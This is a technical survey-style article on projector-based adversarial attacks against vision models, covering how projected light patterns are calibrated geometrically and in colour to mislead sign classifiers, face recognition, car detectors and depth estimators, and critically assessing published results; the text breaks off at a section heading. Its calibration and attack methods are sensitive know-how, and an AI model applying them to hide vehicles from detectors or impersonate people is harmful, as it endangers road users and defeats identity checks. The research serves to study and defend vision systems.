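# Projector-based adversarial attacks and the calibration of geometry and colour

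## How projected light can mislead an image classifier

A projector-based adversarial attack shines a computed light pattern onto a real object or scene so that a neural network gives a wrong output when it processes a camera image of it. The network may classify road signs, recognise faces or sort pictures into everyday categories. Research on the technique began around 2018 as a branch of the study of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a trained model give a wrong output.

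The earliest adversarial examples, which Szegedy and colleagues described in 2013, were digital. An image classifier takes a picture and returns a probability for each possible label. The attacker changes each pixel value slightly so that the top label changes. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, a 2023 survey by Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, gives a toy example in which changing each pixel by 0.5 raises the probability of one class from 12% to 82%. Each change is small, but the classifier computes a weighted sum over all the pixels, and the attacker raises or lowers each pixel so that every change moves the sum in the same direction. Researchers have not agreed on whether this explains why real networks are vulnerable, and the survey describes three competing explanations.

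An attacker who cannot access the image file has to change what the camera sees. Researchers have done this with printed pictures, patterned eyeglass frames and stickers on stop signs. A projector changes only the light that falls on the object. Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) point out in *SLAP* that a sticker on a stop sign affects every car that passes, much as removing the sign would, and someone eventually notices. An attacker can switch a projection on for one vehicle and then off again, leaving no trace. Huang and Ling (2020) observe in *SPAA* that a sticker attack needs a newly made object for each wrong label the attacker wants, whereas a projector needs only a new image.

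A projector, however, gives an attacker less control over colour than a sticker does. A sticker can be black or white on any surface, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that most projections onto a stop sign come out reddish because the sign is red. Bright ambient light washes the pattern out completely.

### From pattern to label

Everything that happens to a pattern between the projector's input and the camera's output image is the project-and-capture process. Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, write it as

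I = π_c(π_p(x), s, v)

Here x is the pattern, an ordinary image that the attacker feeds to the projector. The function π_p models the projector, and π_p(x) is the projected light. The scene s consists of the objects with their shapes and materials, and v is the camera's viewpoint. The function π_c models the camera, and I is the image that the classifier receives.

The steps from projector to camera distort the pattern considerably. The projector does not emit light in proportion to the pixel value x. Han and colleagues model its response as a power of x, scaled by the lamp's output and slightly blurred by the lens. With an exponent of 2.2, a common value for displays, a pixel at half its maximum value produces only about 22% of the maximum light. The surface then reflects some colours more than others, by an amount that depends on the material and on the angles of light and view. Ambient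 light, meaning all the light on the surface that does not come from the attacking projector, adds to the result. The camera compresses the total through its own response curve and clips whatever exceeds its range, so a patch that is already near white can get only slightly brighter in the image. Cameras may also shift their colour balance in response to the added light. The classifier f then turns the camera's image I into probabilities.

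This formula has no separate symbol for ambient light. The earlier version by Huang and Ling, I = π_c(l + π_p(x), s), represents it as l and omits v because the camera stays in one place. A projector can only add light to what is already there, whereas a digital attack can also darken pixels. Huang and Ling give this as one reason why simply projecting a digital adversarial example tends to fail, as the example may require changes inside a shadow that the beam does not reach or more brightness than the lamp can supply.

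How much light the projector adds, compared with l, depends on its output and the area it lights. Lumens measure all the light that a projector emits, while lux measures how much arrives on each square metre, so a lumen figure without the lit area reveals little about an attack. Lovisotto and colleagues give the example of a 2,000-lumen projector, which puts 2,000 lux on one square metre. That is four times the roughly 500 lux of an office, but only a ninth of the about 18,000 lux of a sunny day. Over four square metres, the same beam would only match the office lighting.

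The attacker's problem is to find a pattern x′ for which the classifier's top label is wrong, subject to a limit on visibility:

D(I_x′,v , I_x₀,v) < ε

D is a measure of the difference between two images, ε is the largest difference allowed, and x₀ is a reference pattern, which is plain grey in *VIPA*. Starting from grey lets the projector darken spots as well as brighten them, but it also means the projector is already lighting the reference scene. Stealthiness here means closeness to that grey-lit scene, and doesn't account for whether a passer-by would find it odd that the object is lit at all.

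In the digital case, the attacker finds the perturbation by computing the gradient, which is how the output changes with each pixel, and stepping in the most damaging direction. A real projector, wall and camera have no known formula to differentiate. The attacker could measure the gradient by changing each projector pixel in turn and taking a photograph, but Huang and Ling calculate that a single step for a pattern of 256×256 pixels in three colours would take 256×256×3, or 196,608, projections and captures. So the attacker must either search without gradients or build a model of π_c and π_p accurate enough to use in place of the real setup. Calibration is a large part of the subject because the second approach depends on it.

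### What the attacker knows and controls

None of these attacks requires access to the camera's image file. In *Adversarial Light Projection Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Arora and colleagues (2020) assume that the attacker has a camera, a projector and a photograph of the person they want to impersonate, can light their own face, and either has access to the place where the system runs or knows it reasonably well. For road signs, Lovisotto and colleagues assume that the attacker can get near the sign and control a projector with a clear line of sight to it. Huang and Ling present the technique partly as a way to protect people from unwanted recognition, so the person with the projector need not be hostile.

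Most methods also assume that the attacker can photograph test patterns on the actual surface before the attack begins. This assumption is less conspicuous, but it may matter more to anyone assessing a real installation. Han and colleagues took their photographs from 18 viewpoints. An attacker who cannot do something comparable on site, or on a good replica, cannot carry out the attack that the paper measured.

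Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's internals, including its architecture and trained weights, and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or nothing. The term "black-box" covers different situations. Guesmi and colleagues reserve it for attackers who query the model and learn from its answers, and use "grey-box" for those who compute a pattern against one model and hope that it also fools another. Nguyen and colleagues take this second approach against a commercial face recognition system and call it black-box. Whether an attack needs queries matters more with a projector than with a digital file, because every query to a physical system requires projecting a pattern and photographing the result.

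Attacks also differ in aim. A targeted attack tries to make the classifier output one chosen wrong label t, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. In face recognition, a targeted attack tries to impersonate a particular person, and an untargeted attack tries only to avoid recognition. Targeted attacks are usually harder, so a success rate means little unless the reader knows which kind of attack it refers to.

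A pattern that works for one exact camera position is of little use against an approaching car. The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a pattern for its average effect over many simulated changes. At each step the computer draws random transformations τ, applies them to the image I, and adjusts the pattern to raise the average of log P(t | τ(I)), the log-probability of the wanted label t after the change. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022) lists typical ranges, such as rotations of up to 15° either way and scaling between 0.25 and 1.25 times. The average covers only the transformations the designer included. Wang and colleagues also object that the usual brightness change is unrealistic because it alters the whole image rather than just the target object.

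### One projected pixel

Nichols and Jasper (2018), in *Projecting Trouble*, took the first of the two approaches and searched without gradients. They printed a picture of a horse from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs in ten classes, fixed it to an office wall, and pointed a projector and a webcam at it. They projected a black 32×32 grid with a single coloured pixel, so they had only five numbers to choose, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. They used differential evolution, an algorithm that keeps a population of candidates, tests each one, and builds the next round from those that did best. To test a candidate, they projected it, photographed the result and ran the photograph through the classifier. The probability of "horse" fell from 98% to 22%. When they used a toy car instead of the print, the probability of "automobile" fell from 89% to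 43%, and "truck" became the most probable class at 57%.

Later papers tend to cite these figures, but the second phase of the experiment is more informative. Nichols and Jasper set up a figurine for each of the ten classes, steadied the lighting, and compared the pixel found by search with two cruder treatments: plain white light from the projector, and white light with one pixel placed at random. Four figurines (automobile, bird, horse and ship) kept a mean probability of at least 0.999 for the correct class throughout. The means for the other six were as follows.

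| Figurine | No added light | White light | Random pixel | Searched pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.000 | 0.151 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Cat | 0.990 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| Deer | 0.999 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.473 |
| Dog | 0.993 | 0.512 | 0.482 | 0.386 |
| Frog | 0.888 | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.071 |
| Truck | 1.000 | 0.832 | 0.818 | 0.826 |

The searched pixel has the lowest mean only for the deer and the dog. For the cat and the frog, plain white light gave a lower mean than either pattern. The searched pixel's mean includes all 200 candidates, even the early failures, so it doesn't show how low the best ones went. For the truck, the best candidate reached 0.507, compared with 0.634 for the best random pixel. But the other treatments had only 20 captures each, and 200 tries will tend to produce a lower minimum than 20.

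Nichols and Jasper count six of the ten classes as disrupted. At most five meet the stricter test of a wrong label, because the truck's score stayed above one half in every capture, which kept it in first place. The results show that a small classifier can be fragile under changed lighting, but they give little evidence that the computed pattern caused the disruption. The printed horse and the first toy car had no white-light control, and it is hard to know what one would have shown, because the horse figurine and the different toy car used in the second phase were unaffected by any projection. A white-light control is easy to run, and reporting one would make any later success rate more informative.

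The set-up had other limits, most of which Nichols and Jasper state. The camera, projector and object stayed in fixed positions, so they decline to call the result a 3D attack. The projected square was plainly visible. It sometimes fell on the background instead of the object, and could still change the prediction. Huang and Ling add that the method needs hundreds of real projections and captures for each target even at 32×32 pixels, which makes it impractical at the resolutions of ordinary classifiers.

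### The main methods and their names

Later researchers mostly modelled the path from x to I in some form before computing the pattern. In *Optical Adversarial Attack* (OPAD), Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021) built a projector-camera model into the optimisation. *Adversarial Color Projection* (AdvCP, 2022) instead casts a single colour over the whole scene. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2025) again targeted faces in *ProjAttacker*, and Li and colleagues (2025), in *CAPAA*, looked for one pattern that would fool several classifiers at once. *VIPA* extends that aim to several viewpoints.

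| Method | Year | Target | Lit surface | How the authors calibrate or model the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALPA, Nguyen and colleagues | 2020 | Face recognition | The attacker's face | Matched facial points; colours fitted from projected samples |
| SPAA, Huang and Ling | 2020 | Image classifiers | Various objects | Neural network trained on captures |
| SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues | 2021 | Object detectors, sign classifiers | Stop sign | Small network fitted to captured colours |
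| OPAD, Gnanasambandam and colleagues | 2021 | Image classifiers | Real 3D objects | Explicit model of projector and camera response |
| AdvCP, *Adversarial Color Projection* | 2022 | Image classifiers | Whole scene | Simple linear mixing of colours, with EOT |
| ProjAttacker, Liu and colleagues | 2025 | Face recognition | Face | Simulation of the camera's image processing |
| CAPAA, Li and colleagues | 2025 | Several image classifiers | Physical scene | Neural network, as in SPAA |
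| VIPA, Han and colleagues | 2026 | Several image classifiers, many viewpoints | Physical objects | 3D scene model built from many views |

Both surveys list a 2019 "ProjectorAttack", which is a different work from ProjAttacker. The name refers to *Perceived Adversarial Examples*, a conference poster by Man, Li and Gerdes, who aimed the projector at the camera itself. They projected random noise, choosing its average separately for each colour channel. Lens flare overlaid the light on the camera's view, and under a mostly green beam the classifier labelled a ship on a laptop screen as a frog. Wang and colleagues describe the light as falling on the displayed picture, but the poster makes clear that it went straight into the lens. The attack therefore avoids having to fit a pattern to a surface, a problem that most of the papers in the table address. Wang and colleagues also shorten ALPA to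 "LPA", and both surveys call Nichols and Jasper's one-pixel experiment "LightAttack".

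## Placing the pattern on the surface: geometric calibration

A projector works like a camera in reverse, sending light from each pixel to a point in the scene. The same pinhole model therefore describes both devices, and *Close the Sim2real Gap via Physically-based Structured Light Synthetic Data Simulation* (2024) uses it for both to simulate a 3D scanner. But the two devices differ in position, lens and resolution, so a given spot on a stop sign has different coordinates in the camera image and the projector's pattern. Geometric calibration finds which projector pixel lights each point in the camera image.

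To learn where a projector pixel's light lands, someone has to project something recognisable and look for it on the object. With two cameras, a person could mark the same corners of the sign in both pictures, but a projector cannot take pictures, which *A Note on Geometric Calibration of Multiple Cameras and Projectors* (2024) calls a major obstacle.

### One matrix for a flat surface

On a flat surface, four pairs of corresponding points settle the whole mapping. Let (u_c, v_c) be a point in the camera image and (u_p, v_p) the projector pixel that lights it. A homography is a 3×3 matrix H that maps one view of a flat surface to another:

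λ (u_p, v_p, 1)ᵀ = H (u_c, v_c, 1)ᵀ

The factor λ is whatever number makes the last entry on the left come out right. Dividing by it gives

u_p = (h₁₁u_c + h₁₂v_c + h₁₃) / (h₃₁u_c + h₃₂v_c + h₃₃)

v_p = (h₂₁u_c + h₂₂v_c + h₂₃) / (h₃₁u_c + h₃₂v_c + h₃₃)

The division produces perspective, in which the far edge of a tilted sign looks shorter than the near edge. H has nine entries, but multiplying all nine by the same number leaves both fractions unchanged, so only eight are unknown. Multiplying out the first fraction gives an equation that is linear in those unknowns:

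h₁₁u_c + h₁₂v_c + h₁₃ − u_p(h₃₁u_c + h₃₂v_c + h₃₃) = 0

The second fraction gives another equation, so each pair of points supplies two equations and four pairs supply eight. No three of the four points can lie on one line, or some of the equations will repeat information. Extra pairs help average out errors in marking the points. Three pairs give only six equations, enough for an affine map, which can shift, turn, stretch and slant a pattern but cannot reproduce perspective.

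The stop-sign attack SLAP is the simplest case. Lovisotto and colleagues placed a projector 2 m from a real sign measuring 600 by 600 mm and adjusted the perspective of the projected image until it matched the sign's outline. A stop sign has eight corners, twice the four points needed to compute a homography. Once aligned on a flat, matt surface, the pattern stays in place much as a sticker would, and any camera sees the sign and pattern from the same angle, so the approaching car's camera needs no separate geometric calibration. They measured colours with a webcam and then recorded the attack with a phone, and in their outdoor test they reused patterns computed indoors.

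In ALPA, a light projection attack on face recognition by Nguyen and colleagues, the attacker photographs the face, then photographs the scene again with the projection on it, finds the same points in both pictures and computes a "calibration matrix" that moves the pattern into place. The attacker can mark three or four points by hand or have a face-detection neural network find facial landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. Nguyen and colleagues do not specify the matrix's form. It could be at most affine with three points, and it could be a homography with four or more. ProjAttacker, a later attack on face recognition, also uses facial landmarks for alignment.

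### Depth and the limits of the matrix

A face is not flat, and a single matrix cannot be right at every depth. Suppose a projector and a camera stand a distance b apart, both at a distance z from the plane on which someone calibrated them. A point now stands Δz in front of that plane. Draw a line from the camera through the point and on to the plane, and another from the projector. The lines cross at the point, separate again behind it and reach the plane in two different places, although the homography treats those places as one. The triangle in front of the point has base b and height z − Δz. The triangle behind it has the same shape and height Δz, so its base, the apparent shift, is

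shift = b·Δz / (z − Δz)

If b = 0.5 m, z = 2 m and Δz = 3 cm, roughly how far a nose stands out from the face, the shift is 0.5 × 0.03 / 1.97 m, or about 7.6 mm. Measured on the nose instead of on the plane behind it, the shift is b·Δz/z, or 7.5 mm. If the beam is 1.6 m wide and has 1,280 pixels across, each pixel covers 1.25 mm, so the pattern is off by about six pixels.

The error matters more for finer patterns. A grid of 25×25 cells across a face 150 mm wide has 6 mm cells, so at the tip of the nose each cell's colour lands more than one cell away from its intended position. With 30 mm cells, three quarters of each cell would still receive the intended colour. Sliding the whole pattern sideways doesn't fix the error, because it is zero on the calibration plane, grows towards the nose and reverses direction behind the plane. The error disappears at every depth only if b is zero, which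 means the projector and camera share one viewpoint.

Facial landmarks lie at different depths, so a single matrix can fit them only approximately. Nguyen and colleagues found that projecting light onto one part of the face, such as the cheeks or forehead, succeeded more often than projecting it over most of the face. They attribute this to the system failing to detect a face when most of it is covered. Better alignment may also have contributed, since a forehead is flatter than a whole face, but they did not test this.

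Lovisotto and colleagues say that an attack on a non-flat object needs an added model of the distortion, which must be differentiable so that the optimisation can compute gradients through it. They also tested a bottle, and they show photographs in which the attack worked. The only change they describe for this test is to the mask that marks where the projection falls. Some curved objects may therefore tolerate a flat approximation, although a few example photographs are weak evidence of how often.

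### Measuring every point with structured light

Researchers who build 3D scanners and projection displays have long used a more thorough method called structured light. The projector shows a series of striped patterns that gives each column of pixels its own sequence of light and dark, then a second series that does the same for the rows. A camera photographs each pattern, and the sequences recorded at each camera pixel identify the projector column and row that lit it.

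Each pattern halves the remaining possibilities, so the number of patterns needed is the base-2 logarithm of the number of columns or rows, rounded up. *3DUNDERWORLD-SLS* (2014), which describes an open-source scanner, shows that a 1024×768 projector needs ten patterns for the columns and ten for the rows. Twenty photographs are therefore enough to identify all 786,432 projector pixels.

The usual numbering is Gray code, in which neighbouring columns differ in only one pattern. In ordinary binary, column 7 is 0111 and column 8 is 1000, so at a camera pixel on the border between them, the software might misread all four digits and get a column far away. In Gray code the two are 0100 and 1100, so the worst misreading gives the neighbouring column. The software decides whether a pixel is light or dark by comparing its brightness with that pixel's brightest and darkest values during the sequence,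 so dark red and white areas have their own thresholds.

The result is a table with a projector coordinate for each camera pixel that the decoding could resolve. *Simultaneous independent image display technique on multiple 3D objects* (2016) uses such a table to project separate images onto several shaped objects. This method does not assume flat surfaces or require calibrating the camera beforehand. Gray code alone is accurate only to a whole projector pixel, and finer positions require interpolation. *Pro-Cam SSfM* (2019) interpolates by taking the centre of all the camera pixels that share a code. The 2024 note on calibration recommends phase shifting, which projects smooth waves of brightness instead of hard stripes and directly gives positions finer than a pixel.

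Decoding also goes wrong in predictable places. Ideally, each camera pixel receives light from one projector pixel, but in practice it also receives light from other sources, and *3D Reconstruction using Structured Light from off-the-shelf components* (2022) attributes decoding errors to this mixture. Several camera pixels may also correspond to the same projector pixel, while a camera pixel that images an area in the projector's shadow has no corresponding projector pixel. An attack cannot reach these shadowed areas, however good the calibration is. Huang and Ling mask them out in SPAA, where a neural network learns the warp from sample photographs.

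The table is valid for one camera position. Predicting the view from elsewhere requires the object's 3D shape, which the same measurements can supply. If X is a point on the object, K_c and K_p describe the two lenses, and R and t are the rotation and displacement between the devices, then

λ_c (u_c, v_c, 1)ᵀ = K_c X

λ_p (u_p, v_p, 1)ᵀ = K_p (RX + t)

These six equations have five unknowns (the three coordinates of X and the two scale factors), so each matched pair of pixels determines a point in space. *Pro-Cam SSfM* moves the camera and the projector around the object in turn and uses the shared codes to link all the positions. *VIPA* also uses several positions, and models the scene in 3D as many small soft blobs.

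### A bending model for a car

Fitting a smooth curve through a few dozen measured points takes less work than a full scan. *Transient Adversarial 3D Projection Attacks on Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Yan and Liu, 2024) uses this approach in an attack that hides a car from an object detector, a network that draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a label and a confidence score. A rectangle of light projected onto the back of a car warps unevenly, and the warp looks different from each angle.

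They model it with a thin-plate spline, whose name comes from the way a thin metal sheet bends when someone pins it down at a few points:

P(x, y) = f(x, y) + Σ wᵢ φ(rᵢ), with φ(r) = r² log r

Here f is an affine map, which moves and stretches the pattern as a whole. The distance from (x, y) to the i-th control point is rᵢ, and the weight wᵢ sets how much that point bends the pattern around it. One such function gives the horizontal position in the camera image and another gives the vertical position. To get the control points, Zhou and colleagues projected a checkerboard onto the car and marked by hand where the squares met, in both the projected image and the photograph. The spline interpolates between those marks, so it will smooth over a crease in the bodywork that falls between them, whereas structured light would have measured the crease.

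During the optimisation, a computer bends the pattern with the spline, predicts its colours on the car with a small neural network, and pastes the result into photographs with varied backgrounds. It then adjusts the pattern to lower the detector's total confidence that a car is present. The training photographs cover several viewing angles, and each has its own spline. The attack is white-box and requires measuring the target, or an identical object, beforehand.

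Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car in a lecture room. The projector stood 1.5 to 2.5 m away, and a phone on a sliding rail filmed the car from angles between −20° and 20°. They measured the share of video frames in which the detector found no car. Their headline figure of 100% is for the YOLOv3 detector at 100 lux, at distances of 1.5 to 2 m and angles within 7.5° of straight on. The averages at 1.5 m are much lower.

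| Ambient light | YOLOv3, no attack | YOLOv3, attack | Mask R-CNN, no attack | Mask R-CNN, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 lux | 0% | 59% | 26% | 46% |
| 200 lux | 0% | 31% | 30% | 36% |
| 500 lux | 0% | 23% | 25% | 18% |

Mask R-CNN, a slower detector, missed the car in at least a quarter of the frames without the projection, so the projection added 20 percentage points at 100 lux and 6 at 200 lux. At 500 lux, the detector missed the car less often with the projection than without it. The effect on YOLOv3 is clear at all three light levels, but one other figure is hard to reconcile with the table. Zhou and colleagues report an average of around 96% within 7.5° of straight on, at distances of 1.5 to 2 m. Those angles make up 15° of a 40° range, so if the frames were spread evenly, 96% there would give an overall average of at least 36%, more than the table shows at 200 or 500 lux. The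 96% probably doesn't hold in the brighter conditions.

The paper shows a simulated checkerboard that looks like the real one projected on the car, but it doesn't measure alignment error or test a plain homography for comparison, so the spline's contribution to the attack's success is unknown. Using a scale model also makes the attack look easier than it would be on a real car. Zhou and colleagues equate their distances with 15 to 25 m on a real road, which is right for the geometry but not for the light. A real car has 100 times the surface area, so a projector with the same beam angle would need 300,000 lumens instead of 3,000 to light it equally. A narrower beam would need less because it would waste less light around the car.

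### Searching on the real scene instead

An attacker can also leave the geometry unmeasured and judge each candidate pattern by its real effect. *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation* (Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach against networks that estimate the distance to each point from a single camera image. The aim was to make an object in a 1/12-scale model room disappear into the background of the estimated depth map. The algorithm draws about 30 random patterns, projects and photographs each one, then draws the next batch from a distribution shifted towards the patterns that worked best. The photographs already include any warp or misplacement between projector and camera, so the search accounts for it automatically.

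For comparison, they also optimised a pattern in a simulator. In simulation it erased the right half of a locker from the depth map, but its effect was much weaker when they projected it. The pattern found by searching on real photographs had about as strong an effect when projected as the other pattern had in simulation. This shows that an imperfect simulator can weaken an attack, but the gap does not measure geometric error alone, because the simulator may also have been wrong about reflectance, ambient light or camera noise.

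The search needs many photographs. That comparison used 31 patterns per round for 800 rounds, which took 24,800 projections and captures, and a run against the newer network Depth Anything v2 took 54,400. The Depth Anything v2 run lowered the object's score to 0.312, on a scale where 1 means the object is fully present in the depth map and 0 means it has vanished. Any change in the scene during the search would spoil the comparison between patterns. Kusakabe and colleagues also acknowledge that the projected light is strong and easy to see.

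### Coarse cells and blur

Several attacks use coarse patterns for reasons unrelated to alignment, but coarse patterns also tolerate small alignment errors. Lovisotto and colleagues divided their projection into 25×25 cells of uniform colour so that one pattern would work at different viewing distances. On a 600 mm sign, each cell is 24 mm wide, so an error of 7.6 mm would still leave about two thirds of it under the intended colour. In their training images the sign was between 25 and 90 pixels across, so at the smallest size each cell occupies a single camera pixel. The two sign classifiers they attacked also shrink each sign to 32×32 pixels, or about 19 mm of sign per pixel, so finer detail or an error of a few millimetres would have little effect on the network's input. Zhou and colleagues adopted the same kind of grid.

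The optics of the projector and the camera blurred some of the patterns in OPAD, so Gnanasambandam and colleagues divided the patterns into blocks. They averaged the gradient over each block and gave all its pixels the same update. Most of their objects had blocks of 4×4 or 8×8 pixels, one teddy bear had 32×32, and the stop sign had no blocks. But blocks of 8×8 leave the attacker only one sixty-fourth as many colours to choose as individual pixels would.

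Blur can also come from the projector's focus, because a lens is sharpest at one distance. Nguyen and colleagues had to focus theirs by hand, and they list out-of-focus light among the causes of failed attempts on faces. Blur mixes the colours along the edges of neighbouring cells, so it degrades a pattern that depends on sharp edges more than one with broad areas of similar colour. To steer the optimisation towards smoother patterns, Lovisotto and colleagues, like Zhou and colleagues, penalise total variation, the sum of the colour differences between neighbouring pixels.

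### Movement after calibration

Moving the target camera weakens the attack little if the surface is flat. Gnanasambandam and colleagues moved their camera by 30° relative to a stop sign, and the classifier still labelled it a speed limit sign. The attack failed when they zoomed out a long way. On a car, moving the camera hides part of the pattern, and Zhou and colleagues found their attack weaker between 7.5° and 20° on the side where less of the pattern was visible to the camera. *CAPAA* treats dependence on one camera position as a general weakness of earlier attacks and aims for a pattern that still works after the camera moves.

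Moving the object is worse, because the beam stays in place while the object moves under it. The colour calibration then fails along with the geometry. Gnanasambandam and colleagues, for example, fit a separate colour response at every pixel, and after a shift each response is matched to the wrong part of the surface. Zhou and colleagues state that their attack works only on objects that are still or moving slowly relative to the projector. In one of their scenarios, the attacker drives at the same speed as the target car, but a difference of 1 km/h would move the pattern 28 cm across the bodywork every second. They argue that a few seconds without detection could be enough to cause a crash, but they did not test a moving target.

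Faces move too, and Nguyen and colleagues calibrate only once, before the attack. They compute each pattern to tolerate shifts of up to 40 pixels in either direction, rotations of up to 60° and changes in size between half and double. Their subjects moved their heads naturally for about 30 seconds under the light, and an impersonation counted as successful if any captured image matched the target, so one moment of good alignment was enough. This measure is fair for a system that keeps comparing images until it finds a match, such as a locked phone, but it overstates the risk to a system that decides from a single photograph.

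## Reproducing the intended colours: colour calibration

Even when every projector pixel lands in the right place, the colour the camera records depends on the paint, the room lights, the projector and the camera. Colour calibration finds which colour the camera records when the projector casts a given colour on a given surface.

For a matt surface, a simple approximation treats red, green and blue separately. In each channel,

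c = r(a + p)

Here a is the ambient light, p is the projector's light, and r is the reflectance, the fraction of light the surface reflects. The camera's reading is c, on a scale where 1 is the brightest value it can record. Suppose the surface is red paint that reflects 0.6 of red light and 0.1 of green and blue light. The ambient light is 0.3 in each channel, and the projector can add anything from 0 to 1.

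| Channel | Reflectance | Reading, projector off | Reading, projector at half | Reading, projector at full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Green | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.13 |

The projector cannot lower any reading below its value with the projector off, because p cannot be negative. It cannot turn the paint blue either. The bluest setting, with blue at full and the other channels off, gives (0.18, 0.03, 0.13), where red is still largest. For blue to overtake red, the blue beam would have to exceed 1.5, or the ambient light would have to fall below 0.2. In a dim room with ambient light of 0.1, the same setting gives (0.06, 0.01, 0.11), which is a dark blue.

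If white lettering on the same sign reflects 0.9 of every colour, the blue beam instead gives (0.27, 0.27, 1), with the blue reading clipped at the camera's maximum. Lovisotto and colleagues found that only the white parts of their stop sign could take on bluish tones.

A brighter projector widens the range, but the surface pattern remains visible. Nayar, Peri and colleagues, who aimed to show pictures on ordinary walls and posters in *A Projection System with Radiometric Compensation for Screen Imperfections*, point out that the surface multiplies the light. Doubling the beam's brightness doubles the reflected light it adds on both the red paint and the white lettering, so in the red channel the paint still returns two thirds as much as the lettering.

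Gnanasambandam and colleagues start from a plain grey projection, as Han and colleagues do in *VIPA*, so that the pattern can darken the object as well as brighten it. If the grey beam is at half strength, the red paint starts at (0.48, 0.08, 0.08), and the pattern can lower or raise the red reading by 0.30 and the other two by 0.05. The grey moves the starting point to the middle of the range in the table but adds no new colours to it. This works because most classifiers still label an evenly brightened object correctly.

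Gnanasambandam and colleagues used a grey of 140, on a scale of 0 to 255, on their stop sign. With the common response exponent of 2.2, that grey would emit only about 27% of the maximum light, leaving nearly three times as much room to brighten as to darken. Response curves vary between projectors, however. In *Characterisation of LCD and DLP Projection Displays*, Seime and Hardeberg (2002) measured two portable models. The liquid crystal (LCD) projector followed a power curve, while the digital light processing (DLP) projector, which forms the image with tiny mirrors, had an S-shaped curve. Both also emitted a fair amount of light when displaying black, so even a black pixel brightens the surface slightly.

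### One transform for the whole scene

In ALPA, the face recognition attack, Nguyen and colleagues use a single colour transform everywhere. Let C be the camera's colour response, G the projector's, s the real face, and h the change that the attacker wants to see in the photograph. They look for a transform Υ to apply to h before projecting it, such that

C(s + G(Υ(h))) = C(s) + h

They then assume that the camera is additive, so that its reading of two lights together equals the sum of its readings of each one alone. The left side splits into two terms:

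C(s) + C(G(Υ(h))) = C(s) + h

The photograph of the unlit face, C(s), cancels, which leaves C(G(Υ(h))) = h. The transform must therefore undo the combined effect of projector and camera:

Υ = (C∘G)⁻¹

To estimate Υ, they projected a set of colours on a white background, photographed them, and fitted a regression to the pairs of sent and captured colours. They report that the fit reproduced colours more accurately in Lab than in RGB, but give no error figures. Lab is a colour space with one axis for lightness and two for hue and strength of colour. They also adjusted the brightness and colour intensity by hand when necessary.

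Because s cancels, the transform contains no information about the face. Suppose the white background reflects all the light and skin reflects 0.6 of red, 0.4 of green and 0.3 of blue. Light that adds 0.2 to every channel on the background then adds (0.12, 0.08, 0.06) on the skin, so a neutral grey appears as a weak orange. Dividing by an average skin colour would correct much of this, but lips, eyebrows and stubble reflect differently. ProjAttacker, the later face attack, models the spectrum of skin explicitly.

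The additive assumption also fails for bright pixels. If a pixel reads 0.9 and the projector adds 0.3, the camera records its maximum of 1 and loses two thirds of the intended change. The assumption fails for ordinary image files too, because cameras apply a nonlinear curve to brightness before storing it. With an exponent of 1/2.2, a camera stores a light level of 0.25 as 0.53. Adding a second light of the same strength raises the stored value to 0.73, whereas the additive rule predicts 1.07. Software can undo the curve before adding the two lights, but it cannot recover brightness that exceeded the camera's maximum.

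Another problem is that h is negative wherever the attack requires a darker pixel, and the derivation includes no grey base to offset the negative values.

Most of the impersonation attempts by Nguyen and colleagues still succeeded. Approximate colours may be enough when one matching frame in 30 seconds counts as success, and the manual adjustment may have made up for part of the error. However, one cause of failure they listed was room or directional lighting strong enough to overpower the projection.

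### A network fitted to the real sign

Measuring on the target itself avoids the white-background problem. For printed attacks, researchers often use a non-printability score, which penalises colours that the printer cannot produce. A projector's available colours also depend on the surface. For SLAP, Lovisotto and colleagues therefore fitted a function that gives the captured colour, c_o, from the colour of a spot on the sign without the projection, c_s, and the projected colour, c_p.

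They projected 27 colours onto the sign, covering every combination of three levels of red, green and blue, and filmed the result. In dim light, sensor noise changes the pixel values from one frame to the next, so they took the median of 10 frames for each colour. Because the camera also needs a few frames to settle after the light changes, they left 10 frames without projection between colours to let it readapt to the bare sign.

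For each distinct colour in the photograph of the bare sign, they averaged the captured colour over all the pixels that shared it. This gave a list of triples (c_s, c_p, c_o). They then trained a small neural network F with two hidden layers to minimise

Σ ‖F(c_s, c_p) − c_o‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute errors in the three channels. A network can learn curves and clipping without anyone having to write equations for them, and it is differentiable, as the optimisation requires. Recording the video took less than two minutes, as did the fitting.

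| Ambient light | Camera exposure | Fitted error |
|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 33 ms | 0.020 |
| 180 lux | 25 ms | 0.023 |
| 300 lux | 18 ms | 0.017 |
| 440 lux | 12 ms | 0.015 |
| 600 lux | 9 ms | 0.011 |

Colours run from 0 to 1, and Lovisotto and colleagues interpret these errors as less than 1% per channel. The error is smallest in the brightest room, probably because the camera shortened its exposure from 33 to 9 ms rather than because the model was better there. The same projector light then contributed only about 27% as much to each frame, while the error fell only to 55% of its earlier value. If the camera changed only its exposure time, the error may have roughly doubled relative to the changes the projector could still make.

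These errors were also measured on the colours the network was trained on, so they do not directly show how well it predicts colours between the 27 samples. The attack's success in dim light is indirect evidence that those predictions were good enough.

The network distinguishes spots only by colour, so it makes the same prediction for two red spots even if the beam is much weaker at one of them. Projector beams are often uneven. Seime and Hardeberg measured brightness uniformity as low as 20% for their DLP projector and 30% for their LCD one. Brightness would vary less across a sign that occupies a small part of the beam than across the whole image, but Lovisotto and colleagues did not report how much it varied across theirs.

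### A separate response at every pixel

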